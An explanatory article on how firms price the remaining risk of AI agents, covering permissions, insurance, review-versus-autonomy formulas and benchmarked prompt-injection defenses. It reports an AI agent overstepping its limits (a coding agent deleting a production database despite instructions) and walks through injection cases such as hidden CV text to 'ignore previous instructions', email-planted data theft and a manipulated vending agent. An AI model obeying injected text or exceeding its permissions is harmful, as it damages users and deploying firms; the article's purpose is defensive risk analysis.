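# How organizations price the remaining risk of AI agents when restricting them reduces their value

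## What remains risky about an AI agent, and why limiting it costs money

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending messages, changing records or making payments. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and run code, sort mail and handle invoices. An agent needs access to company data and systems to do this work, and the same access lets it do damage. Part of the danger comes from prompt injection, a security flaw that nobody has completely fixed. A company can reduce the danger by giving its agent less access, but then the agent does less work.

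Some risk, called residual risk, therefore remains whatever safeguards a company chooses. Pricing it means expressing it as a sum of money, so that the company can compare it with the revenue from the agent, the cost of another safeguard, or what an insurer would charge to cover it. If the agent causes a loss, the deploying firm (the organization using the agent), the vendor, an insurer, or the third party harmed may bear it.

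### How permissions bound the damage

An AI agent is built around a large language model, or LLM, a program that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. A model alone can write an email but cannot send one. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop, which *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. The model receives standing instructions from the developer and a request from the user. It may fetch documents from a database, and it may write a plan. Then it writes a tool call, which names a tool and supplies the inputs, such as an address and a message for the email tool. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input text, and the loop begins again.

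*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is a study of AI insurance whose co-authors include staff of several insurers and brokers. It defines agents as systems that act "with limited or no human oversight". An agent's autonomy is the share of its actions that it takes without a person reviewing them first, and a firm can set that share anywhere from none to all.

A permission is a right to read certain data or take a certain kind of action. The model can write any tool call, but well-designed software around it executes only those that the agent's permissions allow. For example, an agent that can read a calendar but not edit it cannot cancel a meeting, though it could still misreport one. This limit holds even when the model goes wrong, because the software, rather than the model, enforces it. It does not prevent harmful actions that the permissions allow, so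 an agent permitted to pay invoices can pay the wrong one, and the payment will go through like any other.

Security engineers therefore follow the rule of least privilege, giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, gives similar advice. TechInformed reported that the agencies warned against broad or unrestricted access and told organizations to start with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

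### Prompt injection and why it persists

Suppose a recruiter uses an LLM to score whether each CV meets a job's requirements. One candidate has added a line of hidden text telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve this CV for interview. The model processes that line along with the rest of its input and follows it, so the candidate gets an interview. The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent obeys the attacker. The attacker needs no password and may only have to send an email or put up a web page.

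Older software had a similar weakness, which engineers learned to fix. In an SQL injection, an attacker types SQL, the language programs use to query databases, into a web form's name field, for example, and the database runs it as a command. Programmers prevent this with parameterized queries, which keep the user's text separate from the command so that the database can never interpret the text as a command.

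David C argues that an LLM offers no place to put such a barrier. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email reach the model as one run of text, and the model only uses that text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Developers put markers between the parts, but the model still processes everything as a single sequence, as Wang and colleagues explain, and an attacker can write text that imitates the trusted part.

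Developers train models to give priority to instructions from more trusted sources, the subject of OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026). They also label outside material as data or scan it for suspicious phrases. These measures make attacks less likely to work, but some can still succeed. David C is especially wary of scanning because an attacker can phrase the same order in endless ways.

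A strict separation would also stop agents from doing some of the work firms want, because agents often have to follow instructions in the material they read. A coding agent follows a project's configuration file, and an office assistant may need to do what a client's message asks. Wang and colleagues found that many defenses look effective on existing tests because they suppress outside material, and those tests seldom include tasks that depend on it.

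Model developers and security specialists still say the flaw exists. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which describes how the company defends its web-browsing agent, compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software-security nonprofit OWASP, called it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026, according to Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026). Constantin's *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (2026) quotes Mick McNeil, chief executive of the agent vendor Deliverance AI, as saying on December 2, 2026 that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection". Vendors have a motive for saying so, since it is easier to leave customers to deal with a flaw if nobody can fix it, but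 David C, who sells nothing, reaches the same conclusion.

Defenses against prompt injection have nonetheless improved a good deal. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and trained its models against it. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's newest model that July, failed on only 0.05% of the attacker's direct injections, in which the attack sits in the user's own message. Indirect attacks, like the one in the CV example, succeeded more often against the same model, 3.77% of the time on average, or about one attempt in 27, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Anthropic did better still with the browser agent of its model Claude Opus 5. The Decoder reports no successful attack across 129 test scenarios, though in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after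 15 attempts was 2.0%.

These figures are attack success rates, the share of attempted attacks in a test that achieve their aim. The probability that a firm suffers a breach also depends on how many people attack it and how hard they try. If the 129 scenarios were independent draws from the attacks an agent will meet, zero successes would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 2.3%. Attackers also improve. When OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on one set of scenarios, both attacking the older GPT-5.1, the humans found a working attack in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%, so a firm that had priced its risk on the human result would have priced it far too low.

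The damage from a successful attack depends on what the agent is permitted to do. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to attack an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in its office. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The agent had permission to do all of these things, so GPT-Red only had to fool the model. But the minimum price allowed was $0.50, and neither item's price went below it.

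### Losses without an attacker

Agents can also go wrong when nobody is attacking them. A model may hallucinate, or present something false as fact; Trout and colleagues mention refund policies that AI systems invented in 2022. An agent may misread a request and delete the wrong files. Its accuracy may also decline as the data it meets in use diverges from its training data. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem, called model drift, in its catalog of insurable threats. The NCSC issued interim guidance on agents in August 2026 after several incidents of "unsanctioned or unintended activity" by AI systems (Heaton, 2026, *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*).

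An organization has to price errors and attacks separately because their frequency depends on different things. Errors grow with the number of tasks. An agent that gets one refund in a thousand wrong will get about ten wrong in ten thousand, and a firm can learn that rate from its own records. Attacks depend on what there is to steal and who has noticed, so a year without them is weak evidence that the next will be safe. Some remedies also address only one of the two risks. Training a model to resist injected instructions does not help it read an ambiguous request correctly, but tighter permissions limit the loss in both cases.

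Either cause can hurt the deploying firm directly, through damaged data or lost money, or hurt a customer or business partner who then sues. It may be hard to tell afterwards which cause was responsible, because a payment to the wrong account looks the same in the ledger whether an attacker or a misreading produced it.

### The combination that makes data theft possible

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. The software developer Simon Willison named this combination the lethal trifecta.

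In a hypothetical case from OpenAI, a user asks an agent to summarize their unread email. One message, from an attacker, contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address, and the agent finds the documents and sends them. The attack would fail if the agent could not reach the documents, did not read mail from strangers, or had no way to send anything out. Some ways to send data out are easy to overlook, however. An agent that cannot send mail but can open web pages can still leak a secret by putting it in the address of a page it requests.

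Breaking the combination stops theft, but other harms remain possible. In a test OpenAI ran, its automated attacker planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent resigned on the user's behalf.

The abilities that create these risks are also most of what a firm pays for. A sales assistant is useful because it can look up a customer's history, read the customer's messages and answer them. Without the records it can send only generic replies, and without the incoming mail it has nothing to reply to. If it may not send, an employee has to check and send each answer, which is a good part of the work the firm hoped to save. OpenAI's safety advice to users has similar drawbacks. OpenAI recommends keeping the agent logged out of websites where possible, but a logged-out agent cannot reorder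 from the user's account. It also recommends reviewing confirmation requests carefully, which takes up the user's time.

David C describes a stricter rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that when an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the firm would let the stranger do. This is good for security, but it would prevent the sales assistant from doing much of its job. OpenAI says that "a model that does less is naturally harder to attack" and declines to count that as useful robustness. Wang and colleagues tested eight defenses and found none that was at once highly trustworthy, highly useful and fast.

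### Four responses, and the price of what is left

Risk managers distinguish four responses to a risk: avoiding it, reducing it, transferring it or accepting it. Avoiding it means not using the agent, or not using it for that task. David C advises that an LLM may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk, and the six agencies ask organizations to consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. A firm can reduce the risk by cutting the agent's permissions, having people review its actions, or running it in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other systems. Mascellino (2026) reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the NCSC urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls in August 2026. A firm can transfer the risk by paying an insurer to bear the loss or getting a vendor to promise compensation.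 If a firm accepts the risk, it pays for any losses itself, so ideally it accepts the risk knowingly and sets money aside.

Most firms will want a mixture of measures. A firm with an invoice-paying agent might forbid payments to new bank accounts, have a clerk approve anything above $5,000, insure against fraud, and accept the loss from an occasional duplicate payment. Transferring risk doesn't replace the other measures, because it changes who pays for a loss without making the loss less likely. Leung and colleagues argue that firms should address the lethal trifecta with controls before insuring against it.

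A firm prices the risk that remains after avoidance and reduction, though the result may lead it to change what it avoids or reduces. It usually starts with the expected loss, which is the average loss per period, found by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. A 1% yearly chance of losing $2 million has an expected loss of $20,000 a year. But the firm loses nothing in most years and $2 million in a bad one. If a bad year would ruin it, paying an insurer more than $20,000 a year to take on the risk can make sense.

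The premium is what the firm pays for the insurance. The deductible is the part of a loss the firm bears before the insurer pays anything. The limit is the most the insurer will pay under the policy. A sublimit is a lower cap within that limit on one kind of loss.

Suppose a firm's insurance policy has a $5 million limit, a $50,000 deductible and a $250,000 sublimit for payments made under deception. An injected instruction leads the firm's agent to pay $900,000 to a thief, and the insurer accepts the claim. After the deductible, $850,000 remains, of which the insurer pays $250,000. If the vendor owes nothing and nobody recovers the money, the firm's retained loss, the part it pays itself after insurance and vendor payments, is $650,000. Raising the policy's limit to $50 million would not reduce this loss, because the sublimit would still cap the insurer's payment at $250,000.

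## Deciding how much an agent may do on its own

A firm should give its agent another permission, or let it take some action without a person reviewing it first, if the added value exceeds the added costs. Those costs are the rise in the losses the firm expects to bear itself, a charge for very bad years, the cost of any new controls, and any rise in the insurance premium. Losses that the insurer will pay don't count separately, because the premium already covers them. Under a similar rule in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), automation as a whole is acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the premium, the control cost and the remaining risk.

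### A worked example

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle 200,000 customer requests a year. The shop can have employees review every action, let the agent issue small refunds without review, or let it do everything without review. The figures are hypothetical, and the savings already subtract reviewers' pay.

| What the agent does without review | Yearly savings | Expected loss | Net value |
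|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $500,000 | $20,000 | $480,000 |
| Small refunds | $820,000 | $120,000 | $700,000 |
| Everything | $900,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |

The shop does best at the middle level. Letting the agent pay small refunds saves $320,000 and adds $100,000 of expected loss. Dropping the remaining reviews saves another $80,000 but adds $280,000 of expected loss. If the shop compared only full review and full freedom, it would choose full freedom, which is worth $20,000 more, and miss the middle level, which is worth another $200,000.

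Expected loss understates the cost to a firm that might not survive a bad year. CVaR95, a common measure of such years, is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Xu and colleagues add a multiple of CVaR95 to the expected loss, and a firm that fears bad years more would use a larger multiple. Suppose the shop's CVaR95 is $200,000 a year under full review and $1.5 million when the agent pays small refunds on its own. If the shop subtracts 10% of CVaR95 from each option's net value, full review falls to $460,000 and letting the agent pay small refunds falls to $550,000, so the shop should still let the agent pay them. Above about 17%, full review becomes the better choice.

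The answer also depends on who pays for the losses. If customers, a vendor or an insurer bear 80% of every loss at no charge to the shop, the shop nets $496,000 under full review, $796,000 with small refunds and $820,000 with full freedom, so it chooses full freedom. Moving from small refunds to full freedom earns the shop another $24,000 but costs the others another $224,000. The shop prefers full freedom once others bear more than about 71% of the losses. An insurer could discourage that choice by charging a premium that rises with the agent's permissions, but customers who bear a loss usually can't do anything similar.

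### Permissions that are riskier together

The danger of a permission depends on what else the agent can do, as with the lethal trifecta, so a firm that judges permissions one at a time can go wrong. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) makes this point about chains of permissions that look harmless individually. It adds that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have authority to approve someone else's access, which an ordinary permission review can miss. Firms should therefore compare whole sets of permissions, as the shop does in the table.

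*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes building such prices into the agent's own software. The agent normally holds a few permissions and can request more, within limits its owner has set. Each extra permission costs more if the agent already holds powerful ones, and forbidden combinations have an infinite price. The agent pays from a budget that refills over time, and the extra permissions expire. The agent sees these prices while planning, so it can choose a route that needs less access. This is an early proposal, and a firm would still have to set the prices.

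### How many actions a person should review

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a simple model of the best level of autonomy. Let a be the share of actions the agent takes without review, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action when there are few others. A further number, β, measures how much worse the harm gets as unreviewed actions become more common, because one error can then feed into the next. The average cost per action is

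T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The first part is the cost of reviews, and the second is the harm from actions nobody reviewed. The book illustrates how errors spread with a manufacturer's purchasing agent that may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. A supplier's web page contains a hidden instruction to ignore a rival's quotes, and the agent orders at 20% above the market price. It makes forty such orders before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have made one. If every order were at the maximum size, the manufacturer would overpay by about 333,000 rupees in total.

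To find the cheapest level of autonomy, take the derivative of T with respect to a and set it to zero:

−c + h + 2βha = 0, which gives a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

This is a minimum, because the second derivative, 2βh, is positive. If the formula gives more than 1, the firm should review nothing, and if it gives less than 0, it should review everything. If errors do not spread (β = 0), the firm should review everything when h is greater than c and nothing when h is less than c.

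The next table gives the best share of unreviewed actions when a review costs $2.

| Harm per unreviewed action (h) | β = 0.5 | β = 1.5 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| $0.60 | 100% | 78% | 39% |
| $0.80 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| $1.60 | 25% | 8% | 4% |
| $2.00 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With β = 1.5, as in the book's examples, the formula gives a best share of 67% when harm is a third of the review cost. The book gives 78%, which is the result for three tenths. Full autonomy is the best choice once h is no more than c/(1 + 2β), or a quarter of the review cost when β is 1.5, although the book says it is not, even when harm is below the review cost.

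A more serious weakness is that the formula treats all actions as equally risky. In the shop example, ending all review saves $400,000 on 200,000 requests, so a review costs $2. Full freedom also causes $2 of expected loss per request. If β is 1.5, then h must be $0.80, and the formula recommends reviewing half the requests. The shop would then net at most about $560,000. If it instead chooses which requests to review by refund size, it nets $700,000 and reviews only 20% of them. The choice of which actions to review can therefore matter more than the number reviewed. Darapaneni and colleagues similarly conclude that a firm needs a different level of autonomy for each class of action. Where the law requires a person to decide, they set autonomy at zero regardless of cost.

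For a single action, Xu and colleagues' rule is to step in when the loss this should prevent is at least as large as the extra cost. Reviewers make mistakes too, however, and the autonomy formula assumes that they never do. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule that allows for their mistakes. Let q be the probability that the AI is right, L the loss from an error, and r the probability that an error remains after review. Accepting the output has an expected loss of (1 − q)L, while reviewing it costs c + rL. Review is therefore cheaper only if

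q < 1 − r − c/L

Suppose the agent is right 95% of the time, a review costs $2, and 1% of reviewed actions are still wrong. Review then pays only when an error would cost more than $50. The shop could use this figure to define a small refund.

A firm with poor reviewers can need to send them more cases, because each review adds less reliability. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of agents in business, calculated how many cases a firm would have to send to people to reach a target reliability. When the assumed success rate of human review fell from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases sent to people rose by 23 percentage points, to 76.3%. Of the 496 policies in that comparison, 311 sent every case to a person, which amounts to not deploying the agent.

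A firm may also run out of reviewers. If one employee can check 40,000 requests a year, the shop needs five employees for full review and one for the middle level. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats human attention as a separate budget, alongside money and risk. Employees facing a long review queue may also approve actions without reading them, which raises r.

### When people overrate the AI

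The employee who uses an AI often decides whether to check its work, and may want something different from the employer. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to the AI and not check. Unchecked delegation saves the worker effort but may lower the chance of success. The worker prefers it to manual work if

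C > (b + ℓ)(p_w − p_a)

where C is the worker's effort cost, b the benefit of success, ℓ the loss from failure, and p_w and p_a the success rates of the worker and the AI.

In the main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker has 14 units at stake (b + ℓ), so they do better with unchecked delegation than with manual work whenever the manual effort costs them more than 1.4 units. The employer has 26 units at stake and counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a cost to itself, so it would prefer unchecked delegation only if the effort cost the worker more than about 8.7 units. No worker's cost is above 5, so unchecked delegation is always worse than manual work for this employer, though it can be a sensible choice for the worker.

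In the basic model, a worker who gains anything by delegating gains most by delegating everything, so a slight improvement in the AI can move that worker from doing all the work to delegating all of it. Huang and colleagues also tried a version in which the penalty for delegating rises with the share of work delegated. Delegation then changed gradually, but some workers still delegated more than was good for the employer.

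If workers believe the AI succeeds 70% of the time when the true figure is 65%, they delegate more and check less. The level of effort above which unchecked delegation looks better than manual work falls from 1.4 to 0.7, and checking looks less useful because workers expect to find fewer errors. Underrating the AI is also harmful, because workers then do tasks by hand that they would have been better off delegating.

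A firm can make this mistake when it sets permissions. If the shop believed that full freedom would lose only $180,000 a year, it would expect to net $720,000 and would choose full freedom over the middle level. Because the true expected loss is $400,000, that choice would leave it an expected $200,000 a year worse off than the middle level would.

Huang and colleagues used a dataset of chest X-ray diagnoses to show how to calculate the model's inputs for one clinician. Over 38 cases, the clinician was fully correct 44.7% of the time alone and 39.5% with the AI's help, but took about a third less time with it. The AI alone scored 36.8%. As the researchers acknowledge, this exercise does not test whether workers behave as the model predicts.

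### How much to spend on security

A firm can also leave the agent's permissions alone and pay for better defenses. The standard model of such spending comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. An attack occurs with probability t, succeeds with probability v and costs the firm λ if it does. They write L for tλ, so the expected loss is vL. Spending z on security lowers the probability of success from v to S(z, v), and the net benefit is

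[v − S(z, v)]L − z

The firm should keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by only one dollar.

For example, if S = v/(αz + 1), with v = 1, L = $400,000 and α = 0.00001, the first $100,000 of spending halves the expected loss to $200,000, for a net gain of $100,000. A second $100,000 would reduce the loss only to about $133,000, so it would cost more than it saved. The best amount to spend is exactly $100,000, or 25% of the original expected loss.

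Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend on security is always less than 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%, for two families of functions. One is v/(αz + 1)^β, where β now measures how effective the spending is, and the other is v^(αz + 1). With the second family, a very vulnerable system may not be worth defending because each dollar reduces the danger so little. If an agent is that vulnerable and spending helps that little, a firm would do better to restrict its access.

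The bound assumes that the firm makes a single decision, faces one kind of threat, and cares only about average losses, so the model does not cover catastrophes. It also assumes that each extra dollar of spending reduces the danger by less than the one before, that new security measures have no fixed costs, and that the firm's spending does not affect how often it is attacked. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) replaces this last assumption with an attacker who weighs costs and gains, and finds that Gordon and Loeb's figures are generally too low.

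Even under Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, the best spending can exceed 37% of the expected loss. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson (2006) constructed functions that satisfy all their conditions but bring the best spending arbitrarily close to 50%. Relaxing one smoothness condition brought it close to 100%. These examples resemble threats that a large enough payment can remove completely. Willemson also saw no reason to think that either of Gordon and Loeb's original families of functions describes a real system.

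Darapaneni and colleagues nevertheless apply the bound to agents, advising firms to spend no more than a third of the expected harm on controls. Following this advice could lead a firm to reject a good safeguard. Suppose the shop expects to lose $400,000 if the agent has full freedom, and a $200,000 control would prevent $390,000 of that loss. The control costs half the expected loss, but it would leave the shop $190,000 better off. The bound also covers only the firm's own losses. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) summarizes later work by Gordon and colleagues, according to which counting harm to others raises optimal spending by at most 37% of that harm.

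For agents, the model's main omission is the work that a restriction prevents, because the only cost it includes is the money spent on security. The shop could stop its agent from paying any refunds by changing one setting, and the model would count this as a nearly free reduction in risk. Gordon and Loeb mention a computer buried in concrete, which is perfectly secure and completely inaccessible, but they say that their model does not address such conflicts between security goals. Farrow (2016), in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, observes that Gordon and Loeb separated information from the rest of the firm's economic activity. That makes sense for a firewall protecting a customer database, since it barely affects how employees use the data. An agent's permissions determine what work it can do, so a firm using the model would have to add the value of lost work to the security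 spending, z.

### When incidents cluster

All these models treat the risk as constant, but one incident often makes another more likely. Attackers return to a method that works, and an agent that misreads a file may base its next five actions on the misreading. Statisticians describe such patterns with a Hawkes process, in which each incident raises the rate of further incidents and the effect then fades:

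rate at time t = μ + k Σ e^(−d(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the basic rate, the tᵢ are the times of past incidents, k is the jump after each one, and d is how quickly the jump fades. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the process with μ = 27, k = 9 and d = 15, which gives a long-run average rate of 67.5, two and a half times the basic rate. Clustering also makes bad years worse, which raises CVaR95.

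Callegaro and colleagues use a Hawkes process to extend Gordon and Loeb's model. In their simulations, a firm that increases its security spending after attacks does much better than one with a fixed plan. They also cite evidence that Hawkes processes describe real data breaches more realistically than models that treat breaches as independent.

The firm should adjust the agent's autonomy in response to incidents in the same way. Suppose a review costs $2, β is 1.5, and an incident temporarily doubles the harm per unreviewed action from $0.60 to $1.20. Under the formula, the best level of autonomy then falls from 78% to 22%, and the firm should return to 78% as the danger passes.

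In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) looked for clusters of incidents in the records of real agents, using 163 coding sessions and 950 runs of multi-step tasks. In both datasets, a model that used the history of past incidents predicted later ones better than a similar model without it. The evidence is tentative because the error labels in the coding data are provisional and the researchers had tried other specifications before choosing their larger test set.

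They then trained a program to decide when a person should take over from an agent and when to hand control back, but tested it only in simulation. People were in control 0.9% of the time when the tendency to cluster was half its normal strength, 46.4% at normal strength, and 73.6% at one and a half times normal strength. The cost of human control mattered as much. Raising its fixed part from 25% below the normal level to 25% above it cut the share of time under human control from 76.0% to 13.7%. All these runs began with the agent in control and assumed that human checking stops errors from spreading, which the two datasets do not establish.

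Such a policy works only if the first incident is small enough to serve as a warning. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. Taking back control afterwards cannot prevent a loss like that, so Yan and colleagues call permissions and separate environments the first line of defense.

### Fitting a model to a company's records

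Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, fitted a model of autonomy and review costs to a multinational company's public purchasing log, which has 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million recorded events. From the log they estimated how often each step followed each situation. Their rule sends a decision to a person if the situation is rare, the usual next step is unclear, or a lot of money is involved. The expected cost of a case is the cost of its automated steps, plus the higher cost of its human steps, plus a penalty for each error the agent makes alone.

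The researchers fitted the model to the earlier 80% of cases and tested a simulated agent on the rest. The agent always chose the step that had been most common in the same situation. Its accuracy on the steps it took alone was, on average, within 3.4 percentage points of the model's prediction. Before deploying an agent, a firm could therefore use its own records to estimate how much review the agent will need. But even a log of this size had limited data on some decisions. When the researchers described each situation in more detail, including the value of the order, about 12.5% of decisions were of a kind that appeared fewer than 1,000 times.

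The log also shows why the share of unreviewed actions can be misleading. An average case has 6.34 steps. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete an average case correctly only about 82% of the time. A firm that measures autonomy by the step will overestimate how many cases the agent can finish without help.

Pal and Bhattacharya's simulated agent was not a language model and faced no attackers. Their test counted a departure from what had happened in the past as an error, though it may have cost the company nothing, and the model's user chooses the size of the penalty for an error. The fit therefore gives a firm more information about the cost of review than about the harm that review prevents.

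Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has yet measured the harm per unreviewed action or how fast errors spread for agents in use. They suggest that readers record an agent's actions for one week, note which were reviewed and which were harmful, and use the results to calculate the best level of autonomy. A week may be enough to estimate the rate of common mistakes, but it will probably not include a successful attack, which could cost more than a year of ordinary errors.

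## What restrictions cost in lost work

To price a restriction, a firm needs to know how much work the restriction prevents. Researchers measure this through benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes when nobody is attacking it. They run the agent on the same tasks with and without the restriction, then repeat the tasks with malicious instructions planted in the material it reads. A common test set, AgentDojo, has 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack, along with 629 attack cases. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare eleven defenses on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The table gives seven of them.

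| Defense | How it works | Benign utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 63.54% | 30.66% |
| Tool Filter | Offers only the tools a task seems to need | 61.53% | 8.34% |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against permission rules | 63.42% | 7.17% |
| ProtectAI | Scans outside text for injections | 40.64% | 6.84% |
| PIGuard | Scans outside text for injections | 43.33% | 0.85% |
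| IsolateGPT | Runs each application in its own sandbox | 6.25% | 0% |
| CaMeL | Plans the work before reading outside text | 29.97% | 0% |
| AgentSys | Passes on only the details the main model asked for | 64.36% | 0.78% |

### Removing tools and limiting changes

Removing a tool blocks every attack and every legitimate task that needs it. A firm can remove the tool permanently or, as Tool Filter does, only for tasks that don't seem to require it. Tool Filter lowered benign utility on AgentDojo by two points, and Progent's rules barely lowered it. Some attacks still worked because they used tools that the task required. For example, an agent that has to pay a bill needs the payment tool, which an attacker can then direct it to use to steal money.

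However, AgentDojo overstates how well agents work under these defenses, because few of its tasks require the agent to choose its next step based on what it finds. When Wang and colleagues tested Progent with the same model on tasks that do, the agent completed fewer than 30% of them when not under attack. By their count, 34 of 41 published defenses cannot handle such tasks.

Read-only access stops an agent from deleting a record or paying out money, whatever an attacker tells it. The agent can still report a wrong figure, or leak what it reads if it can open web pages. In the online shop from the earlier example, a read-only agent could look up an order, but an employee would have to issue the refund.

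The nearest measurement comes from *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), in which Jing restricted where an agent could write on a Windows computer. Separation of duties is the old accounting rule that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive operation. Here, one program drafts an action, another checks it against 17 rules, a third carries it out, and a fourth audits the log. A sandbox also blocks changes outside the agent's working folder. Without these protections, 98.3% of disguised dangerous commands succeeded. The rules and checks cut that to 30.8%, and the sandbox cut it to 7.7%.

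The agent failed 6 of 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%) because the sandbox did not let it write where the task required. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 22%. The rules permitted some locations that the sandbox blocked, such as a temporary folder, so better configuration might recover some of this work. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs its own settings.

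Jing also tried instructing three models, including GPT-6 Astra, to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. This stopped at most one of 30 ordinary tasks, but 90% to 100% of the disguised commands went through. Jing counted every request for approval as approved, so an attentive reviewer would have stopped some of those commands.

### The rule of two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the lethal trifecta into a design rule. An agent may have at most two of the three properties within one session, and if a task needs all three, the agent requires human supervision or another reliable check. Meta broadens the private data property to include access to sensitive systems, and the outside communication property to include making changes, so the rule also addresses harmful actions that involve no theft, such as the vending machine's price cuts.

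The work a firm gives up depends on which property it removes from the agent. Meta's hypothetical email assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, but then it would miss a new customer's inquiry. It could work without access to the real inbox, but that would defeat most of its purpose. Or it could read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Sometimes the missing property can change during a session. For instance, an agent could research on the web and then be disconnected from it before opening internal systems.

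Meta gives no figures for lost work, but the loss can be large. The shop's agent reads customers' messages, sees their records and pays refunds, so it has all three properties. If the shop followed the rule by reviewing every action, it would net $480,000 a year, compared with $700,000 when small refunds go through unreviewed. The shop could argue that its limit on refund size already contains the damage, and I think that argument has some merit because the rule doesn't depend on how much money is at stake. Meta warns that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes and is poorly suited to background work, where nobody is available to approve actions.

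### Keeping the planner away from outside text

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes the plan. Another model, which has no tools, reads the emails and web pages, and ordinary software checks each use of their contents against a policy. Nothing the agent learns along the way can add a step to the plan, which protects against a stranger's malicious email but also makes it very hard to plan for a request to do whatever a client's message asks.

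In Wen and colleagues' test, CaMeL completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Twin Agent* with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which completed 30.9% of tasks with CaMeL and 61.9% without it. They say CaMeL's developers got about 35%, and they attribute the gap to their own decision to limit the planner to three attempts instead of ten to save computing. The choice of model probably matters more than the number of attempts. CaMeL needs a sound plan from the outset, so it should do better with a model that plans better, and these results from two small, fast models may understate what it can do today.

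AgentSys, Wen and colleagues' own system, relaxes the separation. Before each tool call, the main model lists the details it needs, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker model reads the raw result and returns only those details. The main model can then choose its next step based on them, so AgentSys loses much less work than CaMeL. An attacker can still hide an instruction inside a permitted detail. When an automated attacker refined its wording over many attempts, its success rate rose from 0.78% to 2.06%, and to 6.94% on banking tasks.

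How much work is lost to AgentSys also depends on the model. With GPT-5.1, AgentSys reduced benign utility from 84.75% to 74.87%, but reduced attack success only from 3.79% to 0.28%, because the model already resisted most attacks without it. A firm that upgrades its model should therefore check whether an old defense still prevents enough attacks to justify the lost work.

Twin Agent makes the degree of separation adjustable. An Explore Agent reads the untrusted material but cannot act, and a Safe Agent acts but cannot read it. The Explore Agent may send a short hint before each step, and the hint budget is the maximum length of that hint in characters. Hu and colleagues tested the design on 232 software bugs whose reports contained injected instructions:

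| Design, using GPT-5.2 | Bugs fixed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No separation | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Complete separation, no hints | 0% | 0% |
| Hints of up to 100 characters | 62.5% | 0% |

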